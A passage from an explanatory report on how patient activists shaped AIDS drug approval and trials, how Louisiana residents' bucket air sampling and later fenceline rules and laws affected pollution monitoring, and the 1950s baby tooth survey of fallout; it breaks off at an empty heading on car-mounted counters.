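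The FDA made these arrangements permanent in December 1992 with a rule on **accelerated approval**. The rule lets the FDA license a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Activists had called the idea "conditional approval", but Kessler avoided the word "conditional" because he feared insurers would refuse to pay. Deborah Cotton, a Harvard doctor who voted against both drugs, had warned during the debate on ddI that early approval would draw patients away from trials, much as Cooper had warned about the parallel track. A company that is already selling a drug also has less reason to find out whether it works. Hoffmann-La Roche promised follow-up studies of ddC, but Harrington says it never carried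 them out.

### The Concorde trial

In 1989, American researchers stopped their trial of AZT in people without symptoms when the drug appeared to delay illness. Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France continued a similar trial, Concorde, until the end of 1992. They assigned 877 people to take AZT immediately and 872 to take a placebo and start AZT only if they became ill. A later change to the rules also allowed people in the second group to start AZT if their CD4 counts stayed low. The final report, *Concorde* (1994), covers a median of 3.3 years of follow-up. After three years, 92% of the immediate group and 94% of the deferred group were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, 18% had developed AIDS or died.

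Yet early treatment had raised the marker. The Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter, reported that counts in the immediate group averaged 35 cells higher. For years AZT had kept people's counts up without improving their chances of avoiding AIDS or death.

After the researchers released preliminary results in April 1993, the manufacturer lost more than $500 million in market value within days. An NIH panel advised people with 300 to 500 CD4 cells to start AZT, but called waiting "an equally valid option". In Ontario, the number of patients starting the drug fell by 45% over the following months.

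Defenders of early treatment pointed out that 418 people in the deferred group had eventually taken AZT. The researchers still counted them in that group, as is standard, which would have masked some of the drug's effect. But before becoming ill, people in the immediate group spent 81% of their time on AZT, compared with 16% in the deferred group. The trial also recorded 347 cases of AIDS or death, more than all other published trials in people at this stage of infection combined, so it probably would have detected any large and lasting benefit.

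James, the newsletter editor, argued that researchers should check whether the people whose CD4 counts rose did better. That comparison can mislead, because those people may have been healthier to begin with. Comparing whole groups, which random assignment had made similar, was a fairer test of the marker. Seligmann, Warrell and Aboulker (1994), who helped to run the trial, concluded that the results did not encourage early use of AZT in people without symptoms, and that they cast doubt on the uncritical use of CD4 counts to judge long-term treatment.

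The results of the large trial of AZT with ddC came out at a conference in Berlin, two months after the preliminary Concorde results. The combination raised CD4 counts more than either drug alone. But 39% of the patients on it became seriously ill or died, compared with 42% on AZT and 43% on ddC, and the differences were not statistically significant. Fischl, who had led the trial, emphasised a better result among patients who had started with higher CD4 counts. Activists from the Treatment Action Group (TAG), several of whom had helped to win early approval for the drugs, went to the microphones and accused her of searching a failed trial for a subgroup in which the combination had worked.

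### The dispute over saquinavir

In 1994 Roche prepared to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. It had results from a 24-week trial in 302 people, which showed modest changes in blood markers. On 16 June the Treatment Action Group (TAG) and three other AIDS organisations asked the FDA not to invite an application until there had been more discussion. TAG's *Letter to David Kessler* (1994) argues that Roche had studied too few people for too short a time and that nobody had tested these markers with protease inhibitors. It adds that if the FDA approved saquinavir too early, researchers would have to compare later protease inhibitors with a drug that might be useless.

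TAG proposed a large, simple trial instead. Anyone with HIV and fewer than 500 CD4 cells could join and take whatever older drugs they chose. They would also receive either one of two doses of saquinavir or a placebo. People who had run out of other treatments could get the drug through a separate study. Saquinavir seemed likely to have only a small effect, so the trial had to be big. Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* describes a trial of 18,000 people over two to five years, though Epstein gives a size of up to 5,000. The design kept the open entry rules that activists had won. It also went back to measuring whether people stayed well and survived, an endpoint activists had helped to remove.

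Kessler remembered activists climbing the walls of the FDA's building to demand drugs, and now some in the same movement were asking him to slow down. Roche faxed the letter to scores of other AIDS groups, many of which were furious. Project Inform organised a statement in support of accelerated approval, and more than 40 groups presented their views at an FDA meeting in September. Lein, the San Francisco activist, said that the New Yorkers had no constituency of people with HIV to deal with every day, while she answered calls from patients who wanted the drugs. Activists from the rural South told Kessler that the nearest doctor willing to prescribe experimental drugs was a day's journey away, so their members effectively couldn't get a drug until it was on sale.

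TAG also claimed to speak for people the movement had neglected. Harrington argued that the activists who attended FDA hearings were unusually eager to try new drugs and had good medical care. Most people with HIV lacked the latest information and easy access to treatment, and many didn't want to take toxic, expensive pills without evidence that they worked. Both claims were plausible, and neither side had a mandate from patients in general.

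The FDA kept accelerated approval, but Roche did not get saquinavir approved based on the 1994 data. Roche doubled one of its main trials to 3,000 people, partly in response to TAG's criticism, and the FDA approved the drug in late 1995.

### What stronger drugs showed

When Abbott, another manufacturer, tested its protease inhibitor ritonavir against a placebo, it adopted TAG's idea of letting participants also take any of the older drugs. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death in people with advanced AIDS over six months, and the FDA quickly gave the drug full approval. The trial supported TAG's view that researchers could still measure survival, and quickly. But it needed only about 1,100 people, which fit the prediction of some of TAG's critics that small trials would be enough once drugs made an obvious difference.

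Early approval did, however, help patients in the case of indinavir, Merck's protease inhibitor. The FDA approved it in March 1996 on blood markers alone. A trial published the following year found that adding it to two older drugs reduced the share of patients who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%.

By then researchers had a better marker, viral load, which is the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. It measures the virus directly, while a CD4 count measures the damage the virus has done. The new combinations often cut viral load by 99% or more, a far more convincing change than a gain of 15 CD4 cells. After trials linked such falls to longer survival, the FDA came to accept lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval. The San Francisco activists had been right that a blood test could stand in for survival, but trials of the kind TAG wanted were needed to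 show which test to use and how large a change to require.

With better drugs, combination therapy and early treatment, which had both looked doubtful in 1993, also proved effective. Combining drugs became the standard treatment. In 2015 the START trial found that people who began modern treatment while their CD4 counts were still above 500 had 57% fewer serious illnesses and deaths than people who waited. Concorde had correctly shown that early AZT alone didn't help, but its result didn't rule out a benefit from other early treatments.

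Harrington believes that delaying saquinavir prevented serious harm. Roche's original capsule delivered too little of the drug to suppress HIV properly, which allowed resistant strains to develop. Some of these strains could also resist the stronger protease inhibitors that arrived in 1996. The biological evidence supports him, but he was defending his own campaign, and nobody knows how many patients would have taken saquinavir in 1994. Even the weak capsule lengthened survival in patients with advanced disease who took it with an older drug.

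### The record of accelerated approval

The FDA now uses accelerated approval mostly for cancer drugs. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum) covers approvals from 1992 to 2025, excluding vaccines and gene and cell therapies. The FDA had accepted later evidence of benefit for 60% of them, trials were still under way for 26%, and 14% had been withdrawn, including 8% for lack of benefit. About four out of five approvals with a final outcome had therefore ended in full approval. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, a group that supports the scheme, covers all 344 approvals up to the end of 2024. It reports that 54% had full approval, 32% had trials under way and 13% had been withdrawn.

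But full approval does not always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* reports that of 46 accelerated approvals with more than five years of follow-up, 63% became full approvals but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Companies can often confirm a drug's effect on one marker by showing an effect on another. Of the drugs that gained full approval, 44% did so because they delayed the growth of the cancer and 40% because they extended life, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. Outside cancer, the FDA converted 19 of 50 accelerated approvals granted between 2013 and 2024 to full approval, seven of them based on the same measure as before, according to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate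 End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025).

Withdrawals show that the safeguard works, but patients may take an ineffective drug for years beforehand. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA withdrew its approval for one use of Zepzelca, a lung cancer drug it first approved in 2020, because a confirmatory trial did not show longer survival. RAPS's *Study* describes research on three other cancer drugs that failed their confirmatory trials. More than a quarter of the patients studied received one of these drugs instead of standard treatment while the drugs were on the market.

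But patients also die waiting for drugs that work. Accelerated approval has brought drugs to patients about three years sooner, and several of the cancer drugs significantly extended survival, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). Imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001 on early signs of response, turned one form of leukaemia from a fatal disease into one that most patients live with for decades. A patient with no other treatment and little time may reasonably take a drug with a fair chance of working, even knowing that it might not. The argument is weaker when a good treatment already exists, because the patient may give it up for something worse.

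Ending accelerated approval would not end reliance on markers either. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of two decades of approvals for adult cancers. Most were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses based on surrogate markers, with no automatic duty to confirm the benefit later. Accelerated approval comes with that duty. Congress strengthened it in December 2022 by letting the FDA require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval, a condition TAG had asked for in 1994.

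### Eteplirsen and company money

In 2016, families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy campaigned for eteplirsen, a drug with much weaker evidence behind it. The disease destroys muscle because the body makes almost none of a protein called dystrophin, and few patients live past early adulthood. The drug's maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, had based its case mainly on 12 boys, whom it compared with patients from earlier records. About 50 people spoke at an FDA hearing in April, nearly all in favour of approval, and parents described sons who could still walk or lift a cup. The advisory committee voted seven to six that Sarepta had not shown a large enough rise in dystrophin to predict a benefit. Data from another 12 patients then showed that average dystrophin rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks.

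The FDA's reviewers opposed approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, overruled them, and the agency granted accelerated approval in September. Sarepta charged about $300,000 a year for a typical patient. Five years after approval, it had not finished the confirmatory trial. The parents knew better than any reviewer which abilities mattered to their sons. But boys with Duchenne decline at very different rates, so without a proper control group neither the parents nor the reviewers could tell whether the drug had preserved those abilities.

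Companies that stand to gain from such campaigns often fund patient groups. Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017 that at least 83% of 104 large American patient organisations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. At least 39% had a current or former industry executive on their board. In a survey that Susannah Rose and colleagues published the same year, about two-thirds of patient groups said they received industry money, but only 8% reported pressure to fit their positions to a donor's interests. Groups may not notice such pressure or may not want to admit it, and a company has no need to apply it if it funds groups that already agree with it.

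AIDS groups had faced the same problem. In 1992 Burroughs Wellcome, the maker of AZT, gave Project Inform $150,000 for computer equipment and made a small donation to TAG. Staley said he would take money "from the devil" to save his life and his friends' lives. The donation didn't stop TAG from disputing the value of AZT. Roche had influenced activists by controlling the supply of ddC. It refused to provide the drug widely outside trials until shortly before the FDA hearing, and Harrington thinks it did so to make patients demand approval. Rules that require patient groups to disclose donations would not reveal that kind of influence.

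### Trials that closed in Cambodia and Cameroon

Some communities objected to trials that offered them too little in return for the risks. In 2004 researchers planned to give 960 Cambodian sex workers either tenofovir, a drug for treating HIV, or a placebo, to see whether a daily pill could prevent infection. A sex workers' organisation complained of poor consultation and demanded long-term health insurance in case of side effects. Activists from ACT UP's Paris chapter took up the cause at an international AIDS conference in Bangkok that July. In August Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, stopped the trial before anyone had enrolled.

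A similar trial in Cameroon had already recruited about 400 women. Activists there and in Paris said the researchers gave participants too little advice on avoiding HIV and did not guarantee treatment to women who became infected. The government suspended the trial in February 2005. The complaint about treatment concerned the trial's design, because researchers can show that a pill prevents HIV only if some participants on the placebo become infected. They therefore have to decide in advance what they will owe those people.

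The closures also left researchers with less information. The trial that included Cameroon enrolled 936 women in three African countries and recorded only eight infections, two among women on tenofovir and six among those on the placebo, which was too few to show whether the drug worked. Researchers first showed in 2010, in a trial among men and transgender women, that a daily pill containing tenofovir could prevent infection. Two later trials in African women found no benefit, largely because few participants took the drugs regularly. The Cameroon trial might therefore not have given a clear answer even if it had continued.

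UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on AIDS, and AVAC, an American group that campaigns for HIV prevention, responded in 2007 with the Good Participatory Practice guidelines, which they revised in 2011. Under the guidelines, researchers should involve local people from planning until after the results are out. They should discuss matters such as the trial's design, how to obtain consent, which prevention methods every participant will receive, who will treat people who become infected, and compensation for injuries. Researchers should also budget for this work and record the advice they receive and how they act on it. The guidelines have no legal force and give communities no veto, so people who object to a trial still have to persuade the researchers, an ethics committee or, as in Cambodia, the government.

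## What did residents' own air sampling change, and what did it leave unchanged?

Drug researchers had to listen to patients partly because they needed volunteers. Officials who test the air around chemical plants don't need anything from nearby residents, so residents have had less power to change the tests. In the mid-1990s, some fenceline communities in the United States began taking their own air samples.

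In Diamond, a Black neighbourhood in the small town of Norco, Louisiana, some homes stood about fifty feet from a Shell chemical plant. *Buckets of Resistance* (Ottinger, 2010) recounts how residents campaigned from the late 1990s until 2002 for Shell to buy their homes so that they could move away. They believed the plant's emissions were making them ill and tried to show it with a cheap air sampler called a bucket.

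### How the bucket works

The bucket is a five-gallon plastic container with a tight lid. The first ones were paint buckets. It holds an empty bag made of Tedlar, a plastic that doesn't react with the chemicals in the sample. When the smell outside is bad, a resident uses a small battery-powered vacuum cleaner to pump air out of the container, and the drop in pressure draws outside air through a steel inlet into the bag. The bag takes three to six minutes to fill, so the sample can capture a sudden release without being affected much by small shifts in the wind. The resident then sends the bag to a commercial laboratory, which measures the chemicals with TO-15, a federal method that regulators also use for their own samples.

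The Louisiana Bucket Brigade, a nonprofit that trained residents, told them to take a sample only when they rated the smell at least seven out of ten.

The Louisiana Department of Environmental Quality sampled on a fixed schedule instead. Every sixth day, a pump at each station filled a steel canister at a constant rate for 24 hours, so that over time the samples covered every day of the week. Staff compared the results with the state's limits for about 100 toxic chemicals. Each limit applies to the average concentration over either eight hours or a year. A 24-hour sample can rule out a breach of an eight-hour limit only if the result is below a third of the limit, because all the pollution might have arrived within eight hours, making the average for those hours three times the average for the day.

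Suppose a leak raises the level of a chemical in a nearby street to 500 parts per billion for five minutes, and the level is 1 for the rest of the day. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the average is (5 × 500 + 1,435 × 1) ÷ 1,440, or about 2.7 parts per billion. A resident who filled a bucket during the leak would get a reading of 500. The official canister, which samples one day in six, would give a reading of about 2.7 if the leak happened on a sampling day and would otherwise miss it.

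Which of these numbers matters depends on how the chemical does harm. If the risk depends on the total amount a person breathes in over many years, as regulators generally assume for cancer, the long average is the right measure and one five-minute leak adds little. If a short burst can inflame someone's lungs, the average hides the danger. North Carolina's limits reflect this difference, using annual averages for carcinogens and one-hour averages for irritants. Residents near the Louisiana plants believed that repeated bursts also caused lasting illness. Ottinger suggests that experts might have researched that question more if they had taken the buckets seriously.

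Bucket samples could mislead too. Residents took them at the worst moments, so the results didn't show what people breathed on an ordinary day. Smell is also a poor guide to some of the most dangerous chemicals, such as ethylene oxide, which people can't smell at the levels that raise the risk of cancer.

### The shared laboratory method

Regulators had doubts about the buckets. Jim Hazlett, who ran the state's monitoring of toxic air pollutants, said his agency had often found Tedlar bags to be "dirty", with chemicals from the plastic showing up in the results. Other officials and industry scientists suggested that residents might store the bags badly or take samples too close to a cigarette or an idling car. But they didn't question the laboratory's analysis, because the laboratory used TO-15.

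Ottinger argues that this one shared standard gave regulators just enough confidence to follow up on the results. In 1998 a bucket sample from Norco showed high levels of methyl ethyl ketone, an industrial solvent, and other chemicals. Environmental agencies took their own samples, confirmed the result and traced the chemicals to a leak at Shell. In Mossville, another Louisiana community, bucket results helped persuade the EPA to send a mobile laboratory, which traced high benzene levels to a pile of contaminated rags. According to activists, regulators almost never acted when residents complained about a smell but had no measurement.

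Using TO-15 also made it easier for the EPA to test the buckets. The agency's regional office in California approved a quality plan for bucket sampling in one county, and its laboratory analysed some samples and unused bags. Activists across the country then called the bucket "EPA-approved". That was an exaggeration, because the office had judged the data good enough to give residents and local officials extra information, not to prove that a company had broken the law.

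A larger test followed around Houston and Galveston in Texas in 2002 and 2003. When the smell was bad, residents filled a bucket and an official canister at the same time, and an EPA laboratory analysed both. This was a fair way to check amateur equipment. The two results matched well in only some cases, which Hazlett took as support for his doubts. His doubts were reasonable, since any single bucket reading could be wrong. But a reading can be too uncertain to justify a fine and still be a good reason to send an inspector, as the leak at Shell had shown.

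### Peaks and averages

The residents wanted leaks repaired, but they also wanted officials to accept that the air in their neighbourhood was unhealthy. The official standards made this harder. "You can't really take that data and apply it to an ambient air standard," Hazlett told Ottinger. The standards were based on averages over long periods, while the bucket samples lasted a few minutes, so he considered the samples irrelevant to whether the air was safe, however accurate they were.

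He had a point about how activists presented their results. In 2000 residents of New Sarpy, a nearby town, announced that they had found benzene at three and a half times the state limit. They didn't mention that the limit applied to a much longer period than their sample covered. Activists knew about the mismatch and made the comparison to insist that short peaks mattered. But a newspaper reader would reasonably have thought that the air broke the state's rules, which a sample of a few minutes couldn't show.

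But Hazlett's answer didn't address the residents' main objection, which was that the standards measured the wrong thing. He used those same standards to reject their evidence. Some state monitoring stations could take short samples automatically when pollution rose above a set level, but officials didn't compare those samples with the limits either. They used them, like the bucket samples, to look for problems at a plant.

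The campaign probably led to much more monitoring in Norco. Shell and the neighbouring Motiva refinery paid for a multi-year study, which they designed in consultation with regulators, academics and residents. They adopted the state's methods in full, including 24-hour samples every sixth day, and compared the averages with the state's limits. The companies then announced that Norco's air met the standards and implied that it posed no risk to health. Regulators readily accepted the result.

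Even a well-funded activist group couldn't have afforded to answer with a study of the same kind, and using the official method would have meant accepting that only averages count. Ottinger suggests monitors that record continuously, because their data would show both the average and the peaks. Her account rests on conversations with about five regulators and ten industry scientists and engineers, and she had volunteered for the Louisiana Bucket Brigade. Still, she reports the officials' objections fully, and the companies' own study fits her argument.

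In 2002 Shell agreed to buy the homes of Diamond residents who wanted to leave. The buckets had helped residents get leaks repaired and put pressure on the company, but the state kept judging the air by the same averages.

### Monitors at the refinery fence

In December 2015 the EPA published a rule that required refineries to measure benzene, which causes leukaemia, along their boundaries. The agency estimated that the new standards as a whole would lower the cancer risk for more than 1.4 million people living near refineries (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Petroleum Refinery Sector Rule*, 2025).

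Residents' groups helped bring about the rule. In 2012 several of them, including the Louisiana Bucket Brigade, sued the EPA for failing to review its refinery standards on time, and the agency settled by agreeing to deadlines. The lawsuit affected when the EPA acted, but it is much less clear whether bucket results persuaded the agency to require monitors at the fence. The method it chose has little in common with bucket sampling.

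Refineries were using the new monitors by 2018. Each monitor collects a sample for two weeks. The Texas Tribune's *Five Texas refineries polluted above federal limit on cancer-causing benzene last year* (2022) explains that the highest results from the year's 26 two-week periods go into an annual average. If that average is above 9 micrograms per cubic metre, after subtracting benzene from other sources, the refinery has to find and fix the cause, according to *Nearly Half of U.S. Refineries Releasing Benzene* by the Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stricter enforcement.

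The monitors run all the time, so no day goes unsampled, which fixes one of the problems the buckets exposed. But a two-week average hides short peaks even more than the 24-hour canister did. The five-minute leak in the earlier example would raise the average from 1 part per billion to about 1.12.

Benzene levels at refinery fences have fallen by half since the monitoring began, according to *Benzene Pollution from Oil Refineries Decreased Nationally in Recent Years*, a summary by the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund of its study of 119 refineries. That is good evidence that the air improved, but weaker evidence that monitoring caused the improvement. Refineries across the country started measuring only because of the rule, so there is no earlier national record to show whether levels were already falling.

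The study also found that from 2018 to 2023 benzene levels at refineries in Texas and Louisiana were more than five times those in California and Washington. Differences in refinery size explained little of the gap. Eight of the ten worst refineries, including Shell's complex in Norco, were in Texas or Louisiana. At the worst sites, high readings recurred in the same places, which suggests that the operators hadn't dealt with the leaks. All these refineries were under the same federal rule, so measuring the benzene clearly wasn't enough. The Texas Tribune notes that state agencies do much of the permitting and enforcement, and that some states have extra rules.

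Enforcement of the federal rule has also been weak. At Marathon's Galveston Bay refinery in Texas, the annual average for benzene rose from 8.6 micrograms in 2018 to 19.8 in 2021, more than double the level that is supposed to prompt repairs. About 37,000 people live within three miles. Marathon said it was inspecting its tanks more often and had shut down two units that contained benzene. The EPA's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General, found that regulators had taken little formal action against refineries that might not have identified or fixed the cause of high readings. It also found that some refineries used computer models to estimate how much benzene came from other sources. An overestimate could make a refinery falsely appear to be below the limit.

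Refiners also dispute what the numbers mean. Their trade group told Argus Media, in *Report finds benzene escaping US refineries*, that fence monitors help companies find leaks but aren't intended "as a measure of community exposure or health risk." Louisiana's regulators had said much the same about the buckets. This objection is partly right, because benzene thins out as it drifts away from the fence. But people living nearby then need other evidence of their exposure, and much of Louisiana has no monitor to provide it.

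*Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* (Alexander, 2026) compared the locations of Louisiana's 25 biggest industrial air polluters with those of the state's public air monitors. Ten of the plants had no monitor within five miles. The monitor nearest to Dow's plastics factory in Plaquemine, which emits ethylene oxide, was about eight miles away and measured only ozone.

These gaps matter most in an emergency. One evening in August 2023, naphtha, a highly flammable liquid, began leaking at Marathon's refinery in Garyville, Louisiana. State officials didn't start monitoring the air until more than six hours later. The naphtha caught fire around seven the next morning, and residents within two miles got no evacuation order until 10:15. The refinery's fence monitors measured only benzene, whereas Marathon's refinery in Los Angeles continuously monitors more than 15 pollutants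 because California requires it.

### The chemical-plant rule and its exemptions

In 2024 the EPA extended fence monitoring to many chemical plants. Companies would have to measure six cancer-causing chemicals, including benzene, ethylene oxide and chloroprene. They had to start collecting data by 15 July 2026, and the first results would be public by July 2027, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Communities Face Broken Promises on Air Pollution Monitoring* (2026). The EPA required similar monitoring for benzene at some coke ovens, which process coal for steelmaking. Environmental Integrity Project's *Fenceline Monitoring Dashboard* notes that the coke-oven rule uses the same kind of annual average as the refinery rule, but with a lower action level of 7 micrograms.

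The chemical-plant rule promised Louisiana communities air measurements that neither the state nor the refinery rule had given them. Researchers have concluded that ethylene oxide, chloroprene and formaldehyde account for most of the cancer risk from air pollution in the industrial corridor between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. Alexander found that the state's monitors measured none of the three.

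Many plants never had to start, because the Trump administration exempted them. In March 2025 it invited companies to request exemptions by email, and it exempted 53 chemical manufacturers that year. It exempted another 20 on 13 July 2026, two days before the first deadline (Oil & Gas Watch, *Trump Administration gives 20 more facilities a break from hazardous air pollution*, 2026). The exemptions last two years, but the administration is also rewriting the rule (SEJ, *A Hard-Won Rule to Cut Chemical Plant Pollution Is Being Unraveled*, 2026). Across all industries, hundreds of sites have received exemptions from tighter air-pollution rules (Llopis-Jepsen, *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits*, 2026).

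Independent monitoring has continued at some of these sites. In December 2026 a group of air-monitoring experts published data from beside an exempted plant in southeastern Texas, showing waves of cancer-causing emissions reaching a residential neighbourhood, according to SEJ's *Trump Waived Pollution Rules at a Texas Plant. It’s Spewing Carcinogens* (2026). Outside experts can fill part of the gap, but unlike the rule, their work doesn't require the company to find and repair the source.

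### Louisiana's law on community data

By the early 2020s, many community groups had switched from buckets to electronic sensors, which can take readings continuously. In 2022, the EPA gave several Louisiana groups grants to monitor their air. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Louisiana's Law Targets Community Air Monitoring*, companies feared the groups would use the data against them. In May 2024, at industry's urging, the state adopted the Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act. A lawyer for the state's chemical industry association told a Senate committee that the association had helped draft it. A senior EPA official warned at the time that the bill was "inconsistent with federal law."

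Public Citizen's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court brief for groups challenging the law, reprints the law in full. A community group that monitors toxic air pollutants to allege a violation must use an EPA-approved method, with equipment and analysis that follow the latest approved method. It must also use a state-accredited laboratory or provide a quality certificate. Whenever it releases its data, it must explain the uncertainties and how the results compare with the relevant standards. Officials may not use data that don't meet these requirements to support a fine or any other enforcement action. Even data that meet every requirement cannot prove on their own that a plant broke the rules.

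A bucket sample would probably fail under these terms, because the 2024 law applies to the sampling equipment as well as the laboratory. In the 1990s, officials distrusted the bag but still looked into results because the laboratory method was approved.

In May 2025 six community groups sued state officials in federal court. Public Citizen's *Rise St. James v. Burdette* sets out their argument that the law violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government, and conflicts with the federal Clean Air Act. That act lets the EPA enforce its standards using any available information and allows private citizens to sue polluters.

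Much of the case depends on what the law covers. State officials say it limits only the evidence they can use in their own enforcement, and that anyone may still collect data, publish it and criticise a company. The groups reply that several of its requirements aren't limited to enforcement, and that breaking them could bring penalties of up to $32,500 a day, plus $1 million for a deliberate violation. They also point out that the law requires approved methods only for monitoring meant to allege a violation, so a group using the same cheap sensor to report clean air wouldn't have to meet that requirement. The law's text supports the groups on both points, but the state's narrower reading would remove much of the threat if a court adopted it. No ruling had been reported by late 2026.

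Louisiana's threat of fines has already discouraged community air monitoring. Kimbrelle Kyereh, who lives a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks in St. Rose, stopped collecting air samples in her yard for a local group after the law passed. Another group stopped posting its readings, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Louisiana stifles community air monitoring with threat of million-dollar fines*.

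Other states have followed Louisiana. Kentucky passed a law in 2025 that limits the equipment people can use to gather air data for enforcement. *Community-Led Pollution Monitoring Faces Legal Hurdles* (Plunk, 2026) describes it as less restrictive than Louisiana's. By July 2026, Ohio had passed a similar law and a bill in West Virginia had failed.

### Accuracy and cost

There is a good case for strict standards when the data could lead to a penalty, because a false reading could cost a company a fine and expensive repairs and frighten people for no reason. The problems with the Tedlar bags and the mixed results in Texas show that such errors occur. The former EPA officials and scientists Plunk interviewed agreed that the approved monitors are the most accurate, although they said that cheaper ones also produce reliable data. A reading taken in the street also can't show by itself which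 plant the pollution came from, which is a reason not to convict a company on that evidence alone.

The main objection is that few residents can afford to meet the standards. The approved equipment costs up to $500,000, according to a former EPA official, while a group in Cameron Parish, on Louisiana's coast, planned to buy a monitor for about $20,000. Another group used an EPA grant to buy two better monitors for roughly $55,000 each, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Grassroots Air Monitoring Helps People Track Pollution in Their Own Backyards*. The state estimates that a full monitoring site costs $791,000, plus $150,000 to $200,000 a year to run. For $500,000, a group could buy 25 of the $20,000 monitors. Each would be less accurate, but together they might catch a plume that a single, more accurate monitor missed because the wind blew the other way.

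How accurate the data need to be depends on what officials do with them. If the state responds to a false alarm from a cheap sensor, an inspector wastes a trip, but if it ignores a true alarm, a leak may continue for months. So it makes sense for officials to investigate on rougher data but require approved methods before imposing a fine. Regulators handled the 1998 Norco leak this way. Louisiana's law partly allows this, since officials may use community data that meet the standards to check air quality and look for the source of a problem. But residents who can't afford approved equipment have no clear assurance that they can safely report a suspected violation.

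Supporters of the law have offered little evidence that community data have led to wrongful penalties. In *Community groups say Louisiana is trying to stop them from monitoring air* (2025), the head of an association for participatory science told Michigan Public that they knew of no case in which anyone had misused such data in enforcement. This is an advocate's view, but the law's supporters would have had reason to cite such a case.

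Companies don't always have to meet the same standard. The 2024 law exempts plants' own monitoring, which other rules cover, and those rules let some plants report estimates of their emissions instead of measurements. Alexander cites a 2025 ProPublica investigation that looked at sites where the EPA had required temporary monitors and found that 97% had been underreporting. At Dow's Plaquemine site, emissions of vinyl chloride, which causes cancer, were more than 150 times the company's estimate. Industry groups have also helped defeat repeated Louisiana bills, most recently in 2026, that would have made large polluters measure toxic emissions at their fences. In 2021 a chemical association staff member told senators that such monitoring could cause "unnecessary paranoia" and expose companies to lawsuits over false readings.

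Some groups have kept going by avoiding enforcement. With EPA funding, the Louisiana Environmental Action Network runs a website that shows live readings from sensors at four places along the Mississippi River. The sensors don't meet the standard for alleging a violation, so the group hopes companies will investigate the high readings themselves. The chemical association said it was reviewing the data and would take practical steps if it could verify the source.

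## Can volunteers measure radiation well enough to correct official figures?

Radiation looks easier for amateurs to measure than air pollution. A Geiger counter costs a few hundred dollars and gives a reading on the spot, whereas residents who sampled the air near refineries had to pay a laboratory to find out what was in it. One of the first big volunteer projects on radiation used children's teeth rather than Geiger counters.

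### Baby teeth and bomb tests

During the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air. The explosions produced strontium-90, a radioactive form of the metal strontium that takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from the Committee for Nuclear Information, explains how it reached people. Rain and snow carried it to the soil, plants absorbed it, and cows ate the plants. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so it passed into the cows' milk and then into people's bones and teeth. Milk supplied about half the strontium-90 in the human diet.

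A tooth largely keeps the minerals it had when it formed, while bone renews itself throughout life. Baby teeth form between a few months before birth and about the first birthday, so a front tooth that a seven-year-old lost in 1960 showed roughly how much strontium-90 the mother and baby had taken in around 1953. Children lose these teeth anyway, so scientists didn't need to take a sample from a living child.

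Scientists and other residents of St. Louis, Missouri, founded the committee in April 1958. It started the tooth survey that December, a few months after the biochemist Herman Kalckar published a similar idea. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed it, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries, churches and dentists, collected information from parents, and gave children a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The US Public Health Service contributed money, and by 1970 the survey had more than 300,000 teeth, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. Scientists never used about 100,000 of them (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*).

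A laboratory at Washington University, rather than the volunteers, measured the radiation, as History News Network notes, and it found that strontium-90 in the teeth rose steeply as testing continued. Having a laboratory do the measuring avoided most of the arguments about accuracy that the air samplers faced. Parents couldn't easily spoil a tooth, although a wrong birth date would have put the result in the wrong year. The survey measured only exposure, and nobody followed the children to see whether they became ill.

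In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the survey with persuading President John F. Kennedy to sign. The timing makes that hard to accept in full. Diplomats began negotiating a test ban in Geneva in October 1958, before the survey had collected any teeth. Since children lose their first teeth at about six, nearly all the teeth available by 1963 came from children born before 1958. Those teeth could show that fallout was getting into children's bodies, but not the effect of the huge tests of 1961 and 1962. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both superpowers a strong reason to agree.

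The survey probably helped build public support for the treaty, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he spoke of children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones, the harm scientists feared from strontium-90. This is some evidence of the survey's influence, but government monitoring had also found strontium-90 in milk, so the survey wasn't the only source of that fear.

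### How a car-mounted counter works

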